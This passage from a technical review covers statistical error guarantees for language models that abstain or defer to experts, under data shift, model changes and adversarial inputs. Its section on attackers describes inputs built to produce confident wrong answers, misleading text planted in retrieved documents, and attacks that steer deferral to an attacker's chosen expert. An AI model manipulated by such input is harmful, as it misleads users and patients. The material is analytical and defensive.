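The change of data may not be the only cause. Eleven of the transfers used Qwen models, and another of Kotte's tables shows no certificate for these models at a 10% target on either source dataset, so their thresholds may have been unsafe before the data changed. The new data also made success difficult, because at these base risks any method must abstain on at least 33% to 82% of the inputs.

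He also tested milder changes. As he repeated the riskier examples up to three times, the share of configurations that missed their target rose from 8% to 56%. When he calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest, 15 of 25 configurations missed their target. Both results come from the original run of the experiments. An earlier version of his software searched for thresholds without the fixed-sequence rule, which may have added to the failures.

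### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Instead of relying on one calibration, a system can adjust as it receives grades. Gibbs and Candès do this for sets of possible labels. At step t, the system builds a set intended to miss the right label with probability αₜ. It then learns whether the set missed (errₜ = 1) or not (errₜ = 0) and updates:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With a target α of 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so the next set will be larger. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

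"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" proves that, whatever the data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from the target α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting level and γ is the step size. If α and α₁ are both 10% and γ is 0.005, this bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1 point after 18,100. The bound holds because repeated misses eventually push the adjusted level αₜ below zero, at which point the set contains every label and can't miss. In a test on share prices, a fixed level failed to cover the swings in the mortgage company Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept the miss rate close to its target.

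For a system that releases or withholds one answer, abstaining is the safe choice, so an error should raise the threshold. Kotte's adaptive rule does the opposite. It answers if the score is at least λ and then updates

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is the loss if the system answered and 0 if it abstained. With γ = 0.01 and α = 10%, a wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009, which lets more answers through. This isn't just a misprint in the formula, because his explanation also has the threshold falling when the risk is too high.

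His results look like the product of such a rule. Errors would lower the threshold and admit more errors, while a run of abstentions would raise it until nothing passes. In eight of the 16 transfers the adaptive system abstained on at most 10% of the inputs, and in five on at least 75%. He promises the code only on publication, so it is unclear which sign the experiments used. The adaptive rule failed in 14 of the 16 transfers and appeared to succeed in the milder tests, where it missed the target in only 1 of 25 configurations. Until the sign is known, neither result is evidence for or against adaptive thresholds.

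With the sign reversed, the rule would limit wrong answers only as a share of all questions, like Chen and Li's method. A variant that changes the threshold only after released answers would limit selective risk instead. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold starts at 0.60 and γ is 0.01. Each released wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and each released right answer lowers it by 0.001. Once the threshold passes 1, the system releases no more answers. Adding up the steps, as in the proof for label sets, shows that N released answers can include at most 0.1N + 41 errors, which is 14.1% of 1,000 answers and 10.4% of 10,000.

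In this variant, once the threshold passes 1, the system gets no more feedback, so it keeps abstaining even if the questions become easy again.

### A monitor that needs every grade

Kotte also built a monitor from existing statistical methods. For each candidate threshold, it tracks the average loss of all past answers that scored above it, whether or not they were released. It adds a margin for chance that, with probability 1 − δ, is valid at all times simultaneously. The system releases an answer only if it passes a threshold whose average loss plus margin is within the target. With a 10% target and δ = 10%, meeting this condition takes more than 115 graded answers above the threshold, even if all of them are correct.

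The monitor never missed the target on the 16 transfers, a result the paper's abstract describes as certifying none of them. Both can be true if the monitor released few or no outputs, as the theory predicts for data this difficult. On two easier streams, JSON extraction with a 10% target and finding names in news with a 40% target, it released 65–97% of the outputs.

Because the monitor averages over all past answers, a long period of low error can hide a sudden increase. Suppose 10,000 answers above a threshold had a 2% error rate, and the error rate then jumps to 50%. The average reaches 10% only after another 2,000 answers, 1,000 of them wrong, although the margin would make the monitor react somewhat sooner. Averaging over only the latest 500 answers would reveal the change faster, but the margin would be wider.

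### Answers that nobody grades

The monitor also needs grades for the answers it withholds. Withheld answers are often lost, and if a doctor writes a replacement, nobody checks whether the model's answer was right. The hospital then can't tell whether a looser threshold would now be safe.

Kotte argues that without these grades, no system can guarantee its error rate at every moment under arbitrary changes. In his proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate among released answers is immediately 100%. But the same argument applies with full grading, because the system decides whether to release an answer before it receives the grade. The monitor avoids this problem only because its guarantee covers all answers above a threshold, including those it withheld.

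A random audit can supply part of the missing information. If the system withholds 1,000 answers a week, doctors could grade 50 of them chosen at random. If 40 are right, about 80% of all the withheld answers are right, give or take 11 percentage points. The audit takes doctors' time but doesn't expose patients to the withheld answers. The sample must be random, because grading only the answers that someone complains about would distort the estimate.

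Deferral has a similar problem, because when a case goes to one doctor, the system gets no feedback on whether the model or another doctor would have been right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a rejector that learns from this limited feedback while the available experts and their accuracy change. In a small share of rounds, the rejector chooses at random among the labels and the available experts. It gives more weight to the results of unlikely choices to make up for their rarity.

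The rejector is compared with the best fixed rule of the same type, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the expected extra loss grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the average extra loss per round can take eight times as many rounds. The proof covers classifiers with linear scores and assumes, among other things, that the right label follows fixed probabilities given the input. It doesn't cover generated text or guarantee a limit on the error rate. Choosing at random also gives some patients an option that the system rates as worse, a drawback that auditing withheld answers doesn't have.

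### A new model, prompt or temperature

A change in the model, the prompt, the documents it retrieves or the decoding settings can alter the answers, the scores or both.

In the sore-throat diagnosis, the probabilities for the first word were 0.5 for "Viral", 0.4 for "Glandular" and 0.1 for "Infectious". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. If the system computes its score from the rescaled values, "Viral" now passes a threshold of 0.55 that it failed before, although the model itself has not changed. A lower temperature also makes repeated samples agree more often, which raises self-consistency scores.

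Switching to a more accurate model can push the selective risk above its limit if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 700 of its answers pass the threshold, 35 of them wrong. The new model gets 200 wrong but is more confident, so 950 of its answers pass, 160 of them wrong. The base risk has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the selective risk has risen from 5% to about 17%.

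Kotte recommends validating the guarantee separately for each combination of model and software, because scores may depend on the tokeniser or on whether the model's weights are compressed. He offers this as a precaution and reports no experiment that isolates such changes.

The hospital can reuse the calibration questions and reference answers if the questions still resemble those in use, but the new system has to answer them again and someone has to grade its answers. A developer who tests several prompts on the same questions has to divide δ among the prompts, as with several thresholds, or use new questions for the final test.

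### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker can look for inputs on which the system fails. Such inputs aren't exchangeable with the calibration set, even if the set contains older attacks, because the attacker can adapt to the finished system.

Some inputs lead the model to a wrong answer with a high score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are attacks of this type and the system releases all 50 wrong answers. If it also releases 700 ordinary answers, 35 of them wrong, the attacks raise the selective risk from 5% (35/700) to about 11% (85/750). An attacker can also affect other people's answers by putting misleading text in a document that the system retrieves.

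Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a related weakness, in which the model is confident in an answer that a slight rewording of the prompt would change. They measure this by averaging the change in output probabilities over several rewordings and subtracting a multiple of the model's entropy. They also claim that this measure bounds the risk under the worst rewording, but their proof replaces the largest change with the average, which can be much smaller if, for example, only one rewording in a hundred reverses the answer.

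Other inputs lower the score, so the system defers questions it could have answered. These deferrals waste the experts' time and delay other cases. They would also raise the error rate for other users under the queueing policy that Saketos and colleagues derived, because that policy releases less reliable answers when many cases are waiting.

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on a rejector that assigns each case to an already trained model or one of several experts. An untargeted attack makes a small change to the input so that the rejector doesn't pick the best option. A targeted attack sends the case to an expert the attacker has chosen, such as a specialist who is paid per case and shares the money with the attacker.

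SARD defends against attacks on the input by training the rejector against the worst change to each input within a fixed distance. Like the method it builds on, it weights the loss for each option by the total cost of the others. If the costs are 1 for the model, 0.2 for one doctor and 0.5 for another, the weights are 0.7, 1.5 and 1.2, so training favours the first doctor. The rejector has to keep choosing that doctor under every permitted change to the input.

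Montreuil and colleagues prove that minimising their surrogate loss also minimises the worst-case deferral loss, including for suitable restricted classes of rejectors. Like other consistency results, this doesn't bound the error rate of a system trained on a finite sample. They report that their attacks severely degraded earlier methods, while their own method, SARD, remained robust on classification, regression and tasks that combine the two. None of the tests involved generated text.

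The guarantee would be hard to apply to a chatbot. It covers small numerical changes to an input, such as slightly different pixel values, but an attacker can replace words or add a paragraph. It also protects only the choice of who answers. Montreuil and colleagues rely on separate defences to protect the model and the experts, so a case can go to the right model or expert and still get a manipulated answer.

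### Tasks with many steps

An agent that books travel or edits files may take dozens of steps in one task, and each step affects what it sees next. If it books a flight to the wrong city in step 3, it may look for a hotel there in step 10. The steps are therefore not independent examples, even if each one has its own score and grade.

Two successful tasks of 30 steps each contain 60 successful steps but count as only two independent examples. With 95% confidence, two independent successes show only that the failure rate is at most 78%, whereas 60 would show that it is at most 5%.

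The developer therefore has to calibrate on whole tasks, by drawing tasks at random, running the complete system on each, and grading the final result and any damage done along the way. The steps within a task can then depend on one another without breaking the guarantee, as the tokens of an answer do. But if the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, the tasks are no longer independent, and the developer has to reset the notes before each task or treat the whole series as one example.

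The calibration tasks also need to match the length of those in use, because a limit certified on short tasks may not hold for long ones. If every step had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, 18% of 20-step tasks would fail, compared with 63% of 100-step tasks.

Abstaining partway is also more complicated for an agent than for a model that writes an answer. A user can discard a half-written answer, but an agent that stops after paying for a flight leaves the traveller with a ticket and no hotel. The loss therefore has to include the harm from stopped tasks, which depends on where the threshold stops them. A developer who counts only completed tasks could certify a low error rate for an agent that causes harm by stopping many others partway.
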